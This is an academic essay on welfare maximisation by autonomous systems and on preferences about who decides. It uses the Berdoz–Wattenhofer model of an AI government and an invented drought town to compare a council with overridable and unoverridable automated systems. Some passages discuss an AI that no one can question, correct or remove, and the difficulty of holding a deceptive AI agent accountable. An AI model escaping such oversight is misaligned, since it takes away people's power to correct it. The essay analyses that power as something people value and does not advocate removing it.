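# Preferences about who may act, and welfare maximisation by autonomous systems

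## How an autonomous system can be told to maximise welfare

A preference about who may act concerns which persons, bodies or machines make a decision and carry it out, whereas a preference over outcomes ranks states of the world regardless of who produced them. A patient may want a doctor rather than a program to choose her treatment, even if both would choose the same one. A voter may want the elected council to set local taxes while believing that a panel of experts would set them better. Such preferences matter in practice once machines can make public decisions, because the usual mathematics for making a machine serve a whole society scores each option by how people fare under it and leaves out who decided.

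That mathematics comes from welfare economics and from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking.

### Preferences, utilities and welfare functions

In this literature a person's preference is their ranking of states of the world, with ties allowed. If the ranking covers every pair of states, contains no cycles and has no sudden jumps, a theorem by the economist Gerard Debreu guarantees that some utility function represents it. A utility function gives every state a number, with higher numbers for the states the person likes better. Infinitely many functions represent the same ranking, because doubling all the numbers, or squaring them if they are positive, doesn't change their order. Economists call utility *ordinal* when only the order of the numbers has meaning.

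*Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the differences between the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how to derive it from choices under risk. If a resident of a town short of water is indifferent between half a ration for certain and a coin toss between a full ration and none, her utility for half a ration is exactly midway between her utilities for the other two. Anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy their axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Those choices determine the function except for its zero point and unit, which can vary just as they do between the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

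A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, which is used to rank the options. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson gave it the general form $W(U_1(x), \dots, U_n(x))$, where $x$ is a state of society and $U_i(x)$ is the utility of person $i$ in that state. Economists generally want such a function to respect the Pareto principle, which says that if every person prefers one state to another, the first ranks higher. But most public policies help some people and hurt others, and the principle doesn't rank such changes. For example, it can't rank a schedule that gives the hospital more water and the market gardens less against the old one. To rank the two, someone has to weigh the hospital's gain against the gardeners' loss.

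Welfarism is the view that only people's utilities count in judging which states are better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, it combines two conditions. The first makes two states equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them, so a planner cannot prefer one because it contains more freedom, for example. The second makes the ranking of two states depend only on people's utility levels in them, so a planner cannot favour someone on other grounds, such as a disability. Welfarism puts no limit on what people may care about. If residents care who drew up a water schedule, a modeller could include who acted in the description of the states they rank.

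### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which lead to different states with known probabilities. It assumes that each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the preferences of society (or of the planner who ranks lotteries on its behalf) satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. If all three conditions hold, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect rankings.

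Under expected utility, each individual values a coin toss between two prospects halfway between the two, and so does society. If two prospects have the same list of individual values, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's value for a prospect can therefore depend only on that list. The rule that turns lists into society's values must give a mixture of two lists the same mixture of their values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

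Critics have challenged both the theorem's conditions and its interpretation. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to the second condition. Suppose that a tanker holds enough water for only one of two households, and that the planner is indifferent between supplying one and supplying the other. Expected utility then requires the planner to be indifferent between choosing either household outright and tossing a coin, although only the toss gives the two households equal prospects. Anyone who prefers the toss values how the decision is made, since one household goes without water in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a different problem, which is that the theorem becomes an impossibility result when people disagree about the probabilities.

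Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen held Harsanyi's results to be hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a common doubt of this sort, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". The numbers in the sum represent preferences, and unless they also measure well-being, it is unclear why adding them amounts to utilitarianism. The objection does not affect the mathematics, so a planner who accepts the three conditions still has to rank prospects by a weighted sum, whether or not the numbers in it measure well-being.

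### Why utilities need a common unit

The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone the same weight is meaningful only if everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit. If Ana's utility is 3 under plan A and 1 under plan B, while Ben's is 4 under A and 5 under B, plan A wins by 7 to 6. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, including those over gambles, but plan B then wins by 51 to 43. Before adding the utilities, somebody must decide how Ben's gain from choosing B over A compares in size with Ana's loss.

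*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), a later dictionary entry, starts with Harsanyi holding a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot use. To decide which friend would enjoy it most, he has to compare differences in utility between people. Adding up utilities requires the same kind of comparison, but it does not require comparable zero points, because adding 100 to one person's utility for every option raises every total equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A rule that favours the worst-off person needs comparable utility levels, to establish who is worst off, but not comparable differences.

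Harsanyi thought that people constantly compare one person's utility with another's, and that these comparisons are meaningful even though they are often wrong, especially between people from very different cultures. He proposed one function for everybody that takes a person's circumstances and the psychological traits produced by their upbringing, experience and genes, and returns that person's utility. We know its form only roughly. He also conceded that we may be unable to make some comparisons. If people say they greatly enjoy an esoteric abstract art that the observer does not enjoy, the observer may have no way to tell whether their enjoyment is real.

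Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if utilities are ordinal and cannot be compared between people, no general rule for ranking three or more options can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair by people's preferences over that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to allow richer information about utilities.

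### The social Markov decision process

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), computer scientists at ETH Zürich, turn this theory into an objective for a machine. They consider decisions such as setting tax rates and public spending, for which a parliament receives more economic data and pleas from citizens than its members can absorb. They argue that an autonomous government could use all of this information, provided that people can verify its alignment beforehand.

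The model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Building the social version takes five steps.

1. A state $s$ describes the condition of every member of society and of the environment in which they live.
2. The agent chooses an action $a$, and the dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that this action leads from $s$ to the next state $s'$.
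3. Each person $i$ has a utility $u_i(s)$ for each state, between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. The population and its utilities stay the same over time.
4. A power mean combines the utilities of the $N$ people into social welfare:
$$W_q(s) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q}$$
5. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected welfare of the next state, $r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[W_q(s')]$.

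The number $q$ determines how much inequality matters. At $q = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks states as the sum does when the population is fixed. Lower values of $q$ give more weight to the worse-off; $q = 0$ denotes the geometric mean, and at $q = -\infty$ only the worst-off person counts. Suppose two people have utilities of 40 and 90 in one state and 62 each in another. The unequal state ranks higher by the average, 65 to 62, and the equal state ranks higher by the geometric mean, 62 to 60. The values of $q$ a designer may use depend on how utilities can be compared. The average requires comparable differences, the minimum and maximum require comparable levels, and the other power means require utilities for which "twice as satisfied" makes sense.

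The reward is an ordinary expectation. If an action leads with probability 0.8 to a state with welfare 60 and with probability 0.2 to one with welfare 40, its reward is 56. Later rewards count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a welfare of 60 counts as 60 in the first state that the agent brings about, 54 in the second and 48.6 in the third. A policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, therefore has the value

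$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, W_q(s_{t+1})\right]$$

when it starts from $s$. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define alignment by this quantity: an autonomous agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise it.

No real agent knows the world's dynamics or everyone's utilities. The proposed agent simulates possible futures with an approximate model of the world, asks a random sample of people how they would rate the simulated states, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy can come within any chosen tolerance of the best one, with any chosen probability short of certainty, if the world model is accurate enough. Making the tolerance ten times tighter requires the model error to be a hundred times smaller. If welfare means the utility of the worst-off person, a random sample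 of 20 people out of 100 can miss that person 80 per cent of the time.

They doubt that such a policy could serve as a primary tool for social decisions, because it would maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They suggest, more modestly, using the estimates to filter another system's actions, blocking any that might lead to a state from which even the best policy could not reach an acceptable level of welfare. If the world model is poor, the filter may block every action.

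Both versions assume that somebody has already delegated the actions to the agent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define the set of actions as "all the actions that are delegated to an autonomous agent", and their model has no action for withholding them and no reward for delegating them. Since the reward depends only on the next state, two agents that do the same thing in the same state earn the same reward, whether or not anyone can dismiss them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that people may distrust a machine in government and that holding a deceptive AI agent accountable remains difficult, but the distrust they try to cure is of an agent whose objective is unclear. They say that reliable alignment mechanisms have to replace transparent elections in an autonomous government.

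Researchers have since applied social choice theory to the training of language models. Developers commonly fit one score to many people's judgements of paired responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this practice as an implicit voting rule, equivalent under ideal conditions to the Borda count, which ranks an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Researchers use the theory to find faults in the practice, such as a learned score that reverses a unanimous preference, and to design other ways of handling disagreement.

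### A town in a drought

In an invented example, a town of 100 residents must ration water during a drought. Three actors could do the rationing: the elected council; an automated system that the council can question, suspend and reverse; and an automated system that no one can question or overrule. Assume that utilities are comparable between residents and that each actor's rationing would treat all residents alike. The figures include the utility each resident gets from the rationing, but not anything a resident loses because of who decides.

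| Who rations the water | Outcome utility per resident | Total for 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Elected council | 58 | 5,800 |
| Automated system that the council can question, suspend and reverse | 66 | 6,600 |
| Automated system that no one can question or overrule | 70 | 7,000 |

All residents have the same utility under each option, so every power mean from the average to the minimum ranks the three options in the same order as total utility does.

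## What a preference about who may act is

The three actors in the drought town differ in how well they ration the water, so a resident's choice among them reveals little about whether she cares who does the rationing. Suppose all three would ration it identically, in this drought and in every later one. A resident who still wants the council to do it has an *actor preference*, while one who cares only about how the water is rationed is indifferent among the three.

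Someone has an actor preference for A over B for a given decision if she would rather have A make and carry out the decision than have B do so, even though she believes that both would bring about the same outcomes in the same circumstances. An *outcome preference* can't account for this because it doesn't depend on who acts. The fixed-outcome test isolates an actor preference by changing only the actor and keeping the outcome and its probability the same.

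"Outcome" must also include later effects. A resident may oppose the system that no one can overrule because she expects it to take over the town's taxes next, or because she thinks the councillors will forget how to run a waterworks. Both are objections to outcomes, so anyone applying the test must stipulate that neither effect will occur.

To isolate a preference about who decides, the probabilities must also match within each circumstance, not just overall. Suppose three of ten defendants are innocent, and compare a judge who acquits exactly those three with a device that acquits three at random. To an observer who doesn't know who is innocent, every defendant has a 30 per cent chance of acquittal under both. But an innocent defendant is certain to be acquitted by the judge and has only a 30 per cent chance with the device, so he can prefer the judge without caring who decides. To rule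 this out, the probabilities would have to match among the guilty and among the innocent separately.

The test also works only on people who accept its premise. If a patient is told that a program and a doctor are equally accurate but doubts it, her choice of the doctor may reflect that doubt. This problem affects any attempt to measure actor preferences by survey.

### Four attitudes that resemble it

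A person has an *instrumental actor preference* if she prefers an actor only because she expects better outcomes from it. Someone who picks a surgeon for her low complication rate, and would switch to a machine with a lower one, has such a preference, and it disappears under the fixed-outcome test. Wanting to be able to dismiss an actor can be instrumental too, since the power to dismiss protects against bad decisions later. To find out whether someone wants this power for any other reason, one has to imagine an actor that will never give anybody grounds for dismissal. Many people presumably have mixed motives, in which case the test identifies only the part that doesn't depend on results.

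A preference for a fair procedure concerns how an actor reaches a decision. In Diamond's example of the tanker, someone who wants a coin toss between the two households may not mind whether the mayor or a machine tosses it. Elections are harder to classify because they are procedures for choosing an actor. A resident who prefers an elected mayor to an appointed one, when both would follow the same procedures in office, has an actor preference for a procedural reason.

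Some people want to make a decision themselves. A patient may refuse to let anyone else choose between surgery and radiotherapy, yet be indifferent between a doctor and a program if she had to hand the choice over. Strictly speaking, she prefers one actor, herself, to all the others. But this preference doesn't rank the others against each other, and in a town of 100 no resident can expect to set the water schedule alone. Comparing two actors other than the patient or resident sets this wish aside.

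A moral judgement that someone acts wrongly is a belief about an act, and people can hold it without having a preference about who acts. A resident may judge that an engineer was wrong to open the reservoir without authority, yet not mind that the engineer opened it rather than the council. Conversely, a patient may prefer her family doctor to an equally good locum without thinking that the locum would wrong her by treating her. The judgement is often the reason for the preference, but someone who judges an act wrong thinks that others ought to agree, while someone who merely prefers one actor to another need not think so.

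### Culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes

Economists can describe such preferences with two terms from Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A *culmination outcome* is the final result without its history, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process of choice, and in particular who chose.

In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party sees at once which chair is the most comfortable. If a bossy host steers her into it, she is delighted, but if she has to choose for herself, she takes a plainer one. An economist who looks only at the chairs would conclude that she has failed to choose what she likes best. But her preferences can be consistent over comprehensive outcomes. She most prefers that the host choose the comfortable chair for her, then that she choose the plain chair herself, and last that she choose the comfortable chair herself. Sen calls this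 *chooser dependence*, meaning that a person's ranking of the options depends on who is choosing.

The guest's ranking contains an actor preference, because she ranks the same chair higher when the host chooses it. Sen mentions reputation and moral commitment among the possible sources of such chooser dependence. If the guest fears becoming known as someone who grabs the best seat, she is worried about a later outcome, and her reluctance should disappear if we stipulate that nobody will think worse of her. If she finds it inconsiderate to help herself to the best chair, her reluctance remains even then. The example also compares the host only with the guest herself, so we can't tell whether her ranking reflects her view of the host or her wish not to be the one who chooses. To distinguish these, we would have to know whether she would mind the host's teenage son assigning the chairs.

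Preferences can also depend on the menu of available options. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples. A polite person takes the middle-sized of three pieces of cake but, when the largest is missing, takes the smaller of the remaining two. The chooser is the same in both cases, but her choices violate a basic consistency condition, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it.

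Bossert and Suzumura model such politeness as a norm that removes some options before the person chooses among the rest. A resident could similarly exclude an unaccountable water system from her options rather than rank it low. She would then refuse it however much water it could provide.

*Valuing Processes* (Sandbu, 2007) extends the theory of preference to cover processes. It shows that the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency requirement in economics, still holds under certain separability conditions. Under this axiom, roughly, someone who picks one option when another is available should not later pick the other when both are available.

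Preferences over two things are separable if a person's ranking of each doesn't depend on the other. In the drought town, a resident with separable preferences would rank larger rations above smaller ones whichever actor sets them, and would rank the council above the machine whatever the ration. The assumption about rations is plausible, but the one about actors is much less plausible in general. A patient may be happy for a program to renew her prescription but want a doctor to decide whether to withdraw treatment. The guest's preferences aren't separable either, since her ranking of the two chairs reverses when she becomes the chooser. The definition of an actor preference refers to a given decision because, without separability, there is no single answer to whether somebody prefers doctors to programs.

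### Three hard cases

An actor preference may depend on who or what the actor is, such as a human or a machine, or on the actor's relationship to other people. An *accountable actor* must give reasons to those it affects, or to their representatives, and they can correct, sanction or remove it. An actor that has power over others and meets none of these conditions exercises *unaccountable agency*. In each case below, someone objects to a decision even though a more acceptable actor would have produced the same result.

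**The usurper.** A general seizes power, dissolves parliament and enacts exactly the laws that parliament would have enacted. A citizen can still object that nobody elected him and nobody can remove him. Her objection can't be to the laws, which are the same, or to the kind of being that made them, since the general and the members of parliament are all human. The objection would no longer apply if he had won a free election and could lose the next one.

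The case tests the definition only if the general reliably makes the laws parliament would make and nothing compels him to. If his laws have matched parliament's wishes only so far, the citizen has good reason to fear that the next one won't, and her objection may be instrumental. If they match because the army would depose him as soon as he departed from those wishes, then others can remove him, and he is less of a usurper than he seemed.

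Suppose a court draws lots, and the verdict happens to be the one a judge would have given. The definition gives a different answer here, because one matching verdict doesn't make the probabilities equal. The draw could have gone the other way, so the defendant may be objecting to the risk of a wrong verdict. If someone rigs the draw so that it always produces the judge's verdict, then the judge's view of the evidence, not the lots, determines every result.

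In both versions the lottery is a procedure, not an actor. The actor is whoever adopts it and carries out the result. A defendant who complained that nobody had weighed the evidence would have the same complaint if the judge drew the lots in person. He wants a different procedure, whatever he thinks about whether humans or machines, or elected or unelected courts, should decide. He might also want someone to answer for the decision to draw lots, but that would be an attitude to the court, not the lottery.

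**The copied doctor.** Suppose a good doctor has retired, and a program has learned to prescribe whatever she would have prescribed for any patient. It does this without consulting her, since otherwise she would still be the actor and the program would only pass on her instructions. A patient may still object, and unlike the citizen under the usurper, the patient could have either kind of reason. The actor is now a machine, and it may also be one that nobody can discipline, whereas a medical board could have struck the doctor off. Varying these two features independently gives four actors who all prescribe the same treatment.

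| | Others can demand reasons, correct and remove | No one can demand reasons, correct or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A doctor who answers to a medical board | A doctor whom no board or court can reach |
| Machine | A program that the hospital can question, override and withdraw | A program that no one can question, override or withdraw |

The patient objects to the actor's relationship to others if she ranks both actors in the left-hand column above both in the right-hand column and is indifferent within each column. She objects to machines if she ranks both humans above both machines and is otherwise indifferent. She may have both objections, or may object to machines only when nobody can overrule them.

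Explanations are hard to classify. If a patient wants to hear why she is getting a drug, a doctor can tell her, so the test requires the program to tell her too, perhaps by reproducing what the doctor would have said. She may object that a borrowed explanation is not the program's own reason for prescribing the drug. But she could object in the same way to a human locum who read aloud from the doctor's notes, which suggests that her objection isn't only about machines.

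Both automated systems in the drought town are machines, and when their rationing is equal, they differ only in whether the council can question, suspend and reverse them. A preference between them is therefore about standing. The council is human and elected, while the reversible system is neither, so a preference between those two could be of either kind.

### The redescription objection

A decision theorist may doubt that actor preferences are a separate category at all. The argument runs as follows.

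1. A full description of an outcome includes every feature that the person choosing cares about.
2. If a resident cares whether the council or a machine sets the ration, then who sets it is such a feature.
3. "Ten litres a day, set by the council" and "ten litres a day, set by a machine" are therefore different outcomes.
4. A preference between different outcomes is an outcome preference.
5. So the resident's actor preference is an outcome preference, and the same goes for every other actor preference.

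The opening premise is close to orthodox. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard forms in 1954, wanted descriptions of the world to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). The problem is at the fourth step, where the meaning of "outcome" changes. Until then it means a comprehensive outcome, but an outcome preference, as defined above, ranks culmination outcomes. If "outcome" has the wide sense throughout, the conclusion is true, but it means only that people who care who decides have preferences about something.

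A more serious version of the objection is that, even if the two senses differ, there is no reason to keep the narrow one if the wide one can accommodate everything that people value. The usual answer is that a theory in which outcomes can include anything rules nothing out. John Broome made this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, which Mamou sets out. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

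The same redescription could defend anybody against a charge of inconsistency. A resident might prefer the council to the reversible system, the reversible system to the irreversible one, and the irreversible one to the council. She could then say that the council is one outcome when the alternative is the reversible system and a different outcome when the alternative is the irreversible one. In a 1975 passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, the psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without constraints on such redescriptions "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

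Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could rationally lead a person to prefer one to the other. He also considers a variant that lets people draw any distinctions they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no good reason to care about the difference. Either version admits some preferences about actors and excludes others. If the power to remove whoever sets one's ration is a reason to care who sets it, then rations from a removable and an irremovable actor are different outcomes. A resident who wants her ration set by an official whose surname begins with M has no such reason, so on Broome's principle the same ration set by an official with another surname is the same outcome. A bare dislike of machines is harder to classify, because doing so requires first saying what would make the dislike rational.

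Baccelli and Mongin find "rational" ambiguous here. It may mean only that the person's choices fit together once we credit her with the preference, or that the preference itself is justified. They also endorse James Dreier's objection that an observer can often find a reason that would make sense of someone's choices but was never that person's reason. Following Dreier, they would instead distinguish outcomes only where the person actually has a preference between them. On this view the resident's fondness for officials called M would count if it were real. They consider Dreier's principle the best on offer, with Broome's as a stand-in when nobody can find out what the person's preferences are.

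Finding out is difficult in Maurice's case because Dreier would ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative to home was Rome, a choice nobody could ever offer him. Mamou argues that preferences over such imaginary pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient to vindicate him. Actor preferences are easier to find out about, because people do face choices of roughly the right form. A town can hold a referendum on whether the council or a machine should apply an agreed water schedule, and a patient can decide whether a doctor or a program will give her a treatment on which both agree. The outcomes in real cases seldom match exactly, so the fixed-outcome test is an idealised version of these choices.

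Even a legitimate redescription may achieve little by itself. Baccelli and Mongin observe that if each piece of cake carries a label listing what else was on the plate, the polite person no longer violates the consistency condition, but only because no menu is then part of another, so the condition never applies. Similarly, if every combination of ration and actor is treated simply as a separate outcome, nothing connects a resident's ranking of rations under the council with her ranking of the same rations under a machine. Stating such a connection, as the separability conditions do, requires treating the ration and the actor as two parts of the outcome.

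Theorists disagree about whether the extra structure belongs in the utility function or in the decision rule. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on Baccelli and Mongin, would keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and revise the rule. For actor preferences, either approach must distinguish what people receive from who decided that they should receive it.

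The redescription objection is therefore right that an actor preference is a preference between comprehensive outcomes, but it doesn't follow that the actor is like any other feature of an outcome. An automated system can raise a resident's ration from ten litres to twelve by choosing a different schedule, but whichever schedule it chooses, the council won't have chosen it.

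## Writing the actor into a model of preferences

A modeller can separate the ration from the actor by describing each option as a pair $(x, a)$, where $x$ is the outcome and $a$ is the actor who brings it about. A person then ranks the pairs. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, traces this approach to Kenneth Arrow, who observed that someone may prefer to reach a given distribution of goods through the free market rather than government rationing.

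### Actor costs

The simplest model subtracts a fixed amount for each actor:

$$v(x,a) = u(x) - c(a)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the person's utility for the outcome alone, and the *actor cost* $c(a)$ is the utility she loses, by her own ranking, because $a$ decides. In the drought town, the answerable system is the one that the council can question, suspend and reverse, and the unanswerable system is the one that nobody can question or overrule. Suppose one resident has actor costs of 0 for the council, 2 for the answerable system and 10 for the unanswerable one.

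| Who rations the water | Outcome utility $u(x)$ | Actor cost $c(a)$ | Utility of the pair $v(x,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Answerable system | 66 | 2 | 64 |
| Unanswerable system | 70 | 10 | 60 |

She ranks the answerable system first, the unanswerable system second and the council last. The unanswerable system beats the council because its rationing is worth 12 units more to her, and her objection to it subtracts only 10. If the deductions for the other two options stayed the same, she would rank the unanswerable system first at any deduction below 6 and last at any deduction above 12.

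The costs are in the same unit as her outcome utility, so a cost of 10 means she is indifferent between an outcome worth 70 from the unanswerable system and one worth 60 from the council. Only the differences between costs matter, because adding 5 to all three would lower every total by 5. Setting the council's cost at zero is therefore a convention, and an actor she likes better than the council would have a negative cost. Someone with purely instrumental actor preferences has the same cost for every actor.

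The formula assumes that an actor lowers her utility by the same amount whatever the outcome. This is a stronger assumption than separability, which requires only that her ranking of the actors stay the same. Two coin tosses show the difference. In the first, she gets either an outcome worth 70 from the unanswerable system or one worth 58 from the council. In the second, the council provides the outcome worth 70 and the unanswerable system the one worth 58. After the deductions for the actors, both tosses have an expected utility of 59 under the formula. But a resident might find an unaccountable actor bearable when it rations well and intolerable when it rations badly. She would then prefer the first toss, and no set of fixed deductions could represent that preference.

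The formula also fails if the penalty $c(a)$ for an actor grows with the stakes. Suppose the resident's penalty for the unanswerable system is 1 when it schedules the park fountain, 10 when it rations water, and 40 when it chooses which hospital wards lose water first. If the penalties for all actors grow in the same proportion, a modeller could multiply $c(a)$ by a number for the stakes, here 0.1, 1 and 4. Otherwise, each kind of decision needs its own list of penalties. Allowing a separate penalty $c(x,a)$ for every pair would bring back the problem of unrestricted redescription, because setting $c(x,a) = u(x) - v(x,a)$ fits the model to any utility function over pairs.

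### Lexical and threshold preferences

Some residents would reject the unanswerable system however well it rationed. Their preferences may be *lexical*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. In one version, a resident sorts actors into acceptable and unacceptable, ranks every option with an acceptable actor above every option with an unacceptable one, and uses $v$ only to rank options within each class. If she finds only the unanswerable system unacceptable, raising its outcome utility from 70 to 100 doesn't move it from last place. She can still rank a competent unanswerable system above an incompetent one, which she couldn't do if she had excluded such systems from her options. A stricter resident ranks the actors one by one and compares outcomes only between options with the same actor.

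A *threshold* preference allows a very large gain to make up for an unacceptable actor. One way to model it is to give the unanswerable system a large but finite penalty, such as 30. Its total is then 40, and it would need an outcome utility above 94 to beat the answerable system. Another way is to set a cut-off, so that the resident ranks the unanswerable system below every acceptable actor if its outcome utility is under 95, and ignores who acted if it is 95 or more.

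| Preference | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Unanswerable | Answerable | Council |
| Costs of 0, 2 and 10 | Answerable | Unanswerable | Council |
| Costs of 0, 2 and 30 | Answerable | Council | Unanswerable |
| Cut-off at 95 | Answerable | Council | Unanswerable |
| Lexical, with two classes | Answerable | Council | Unanswerable |
| Lexical, actor by actor | Council | Answerable | Unanswerable |

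Three of these preferences rank the options identically. They differ in whether they are continuous, and economists use two conditions under that name.

Debreu's theorem requires continuity over outcomes, meaning that preferences don't jump suddenly as outcomes change gradually. Finite, fixed penalties satisfy this condition if $u$ is continuous. The cut-off violates it, since the resident ranks the unanswerable system below the council at outcome utilities of 94.9, 94.99 and 94.999, but above it at 95. The lexical preference with two classes satisfies it, because no gradual change in the ration turns an unacceptable actor into an acceptable one. If outcome utilities run from 0 to 100, a modeller can represent this preference over options with certain outcomes by giving the unanswerable system a penalty of 110, which no improvement in the outcome could offset.

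Lexical preferences violate continuity over outcomes when the feature that comes first is a matter of degree. Suppose a resident always prefers a system that lets the council reverse a larger share of the system's decisions, and considers the ration only when the shares are equal. She prefers a poor ration with any share above 50 per cent, even 50.01, to a good ration with a share of 50 per cent, but if both shares are exactly 50 per cent, she prefers the good ration. No utility function can represent her ranking. Such a function would have to give each share its own interval of numbers, running from the worst ration to the best, with no two intervals overlapping. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more possible shares than fractions.

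The other condition, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, concerns gambles. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C must be as good to her as B. Here A is the answerable system, B the council and C the unanswerable system. A resident who refuses any chance of the unanswerable system, however small, violates the axiom. One with a cost of 110 satisfies it. She values the answerable system at 64, the council at 58 and the unanswerable system at −40, so she prefers a gamble between the two systems to the council if the chance of the unanswerable system is below about 5.8 per cent. The two residents agree about every option that involves no risk. The resident with the cut-off can also satisfy the axiom, even though her preferences jump when the outcome changes.

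### Who may choose what

All these models identify the actor by a label, such as "council" or "unanswerable system", without describing what anyone can do. Game theorists describe powers with a *game form*, which consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of each combination of strategies. Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game.

Social choice theorists took up game forms in a dispute about rights. Sen had proposed a necessary condition for a person to have a right, based on her preferences. There must be two states of society, differing only in some private matter of hers, such that society never chooses the one she likes less when the other is available. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) discusses a counterexample that Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura published in 1992. A man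 and a woman each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's preferences. He likes their shirts to match and she likes them to differ. Each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad, and with their particular rankings both choose white. She would have preferred to wear blue while he wore white. If her right requires that society never choose white for both when the outcome she prefers is available, society has violated it, although nobody interfered with her choice. In a game form, her right is that she may choose either shirt, and no one has violated it.

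Gärdenfors described rights in terms of outcomes in 1981, and Sugden expressed much the same idea in terms of permitted actions in 1985. Pattanaik and Xu discuss a version in which play unfolds step by step and only some of the actions available at each step are permissible.

This version can represent the difference between the two automated systems. Suppose the answerable system posts a water schedule every Monday, and the council may then let it stand, demand an explanation or replace it. The unanswerable system also posts a schedule, but the council has no permissible move afterwards. If the council never finds a reason to intervene, residents get the same water every week under both systems, but the game forms still differ. A resident who values the council's power even when it goes unused can therefore rank the first game form above the second.

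Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation*, combine such rankings with preferences over outcomes. Each person ranks pairs of a social state and a decision-making mechanism. The paper treats a structure of rights as a mechanism and models it using game forms. In Suzumura's notation, $(x, \theta_1)\,Q_i\,(y, \theta_2)$ means that person $i$ finds outcome $x$ through mechanism $\theta_1$ at least as good as outcome $y$ through mechanism $\theta_2$. The framework distinguishes the role of preferences in conferring rights from their role in how people use those rights. For example, a resident may want the council to have the power to reverse a schedule, and the councillors' views about water then determine when they use that power.

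Suzumura uses a story about a cake to illustrate why each pair needs its second entry. In one version, a father cuts the cake into three equal pieces and tells his children to take them or leave them. In the other, the children discuss how to divide it and agree on equal pieces. Each child gets the same amount of cake in both versions, but has a right to take part in the decision only in the second. He gives a similar example from his work with Pattanaik, in which a planning board assigns everyone the goods they would have obtained by voluntary exchange.

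The actor-cost formula still applies if $c$ depends on the mechanism instead of the actor's label, and we can then ask which powers account for the cost. The resident's costs for the two automated systems differ by 8, so if the systems differ only in the council's powers over them, those powers are worth 8 to her. The other 2 units come from whatever distinguishes the answerable system from the council.

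Game forms leave out some things that people care about. If a program takes over a doctor's position with the same permitted actions, the game form stays the same, so a modeller who wants to represent a dislike of machines still has to label the players. Game forms also leave out motives. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may be free to dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. The forbidden dismissal and the permitted one can be the same action. Similarly, a water official may be allowed to postpone a household's delivery, but not as punishment for complaining to the council.

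A modeller can also lose information by reducing a game form to an effectivity function, a table of the outcomes that each group can guarantee. *Rights as alternative game forms* (Deb, 2004) identifies three dimensions of rights (protocol, autonomy and power) and proves that the table captures everything relevant to rights if a certain condition holds. Otherwise, the table could omit the difference between a council that must approve each schedule in advance and one that may replace it the same morning. Both can secure the same schedules, but a resident may prefer the rule that requires approval first.

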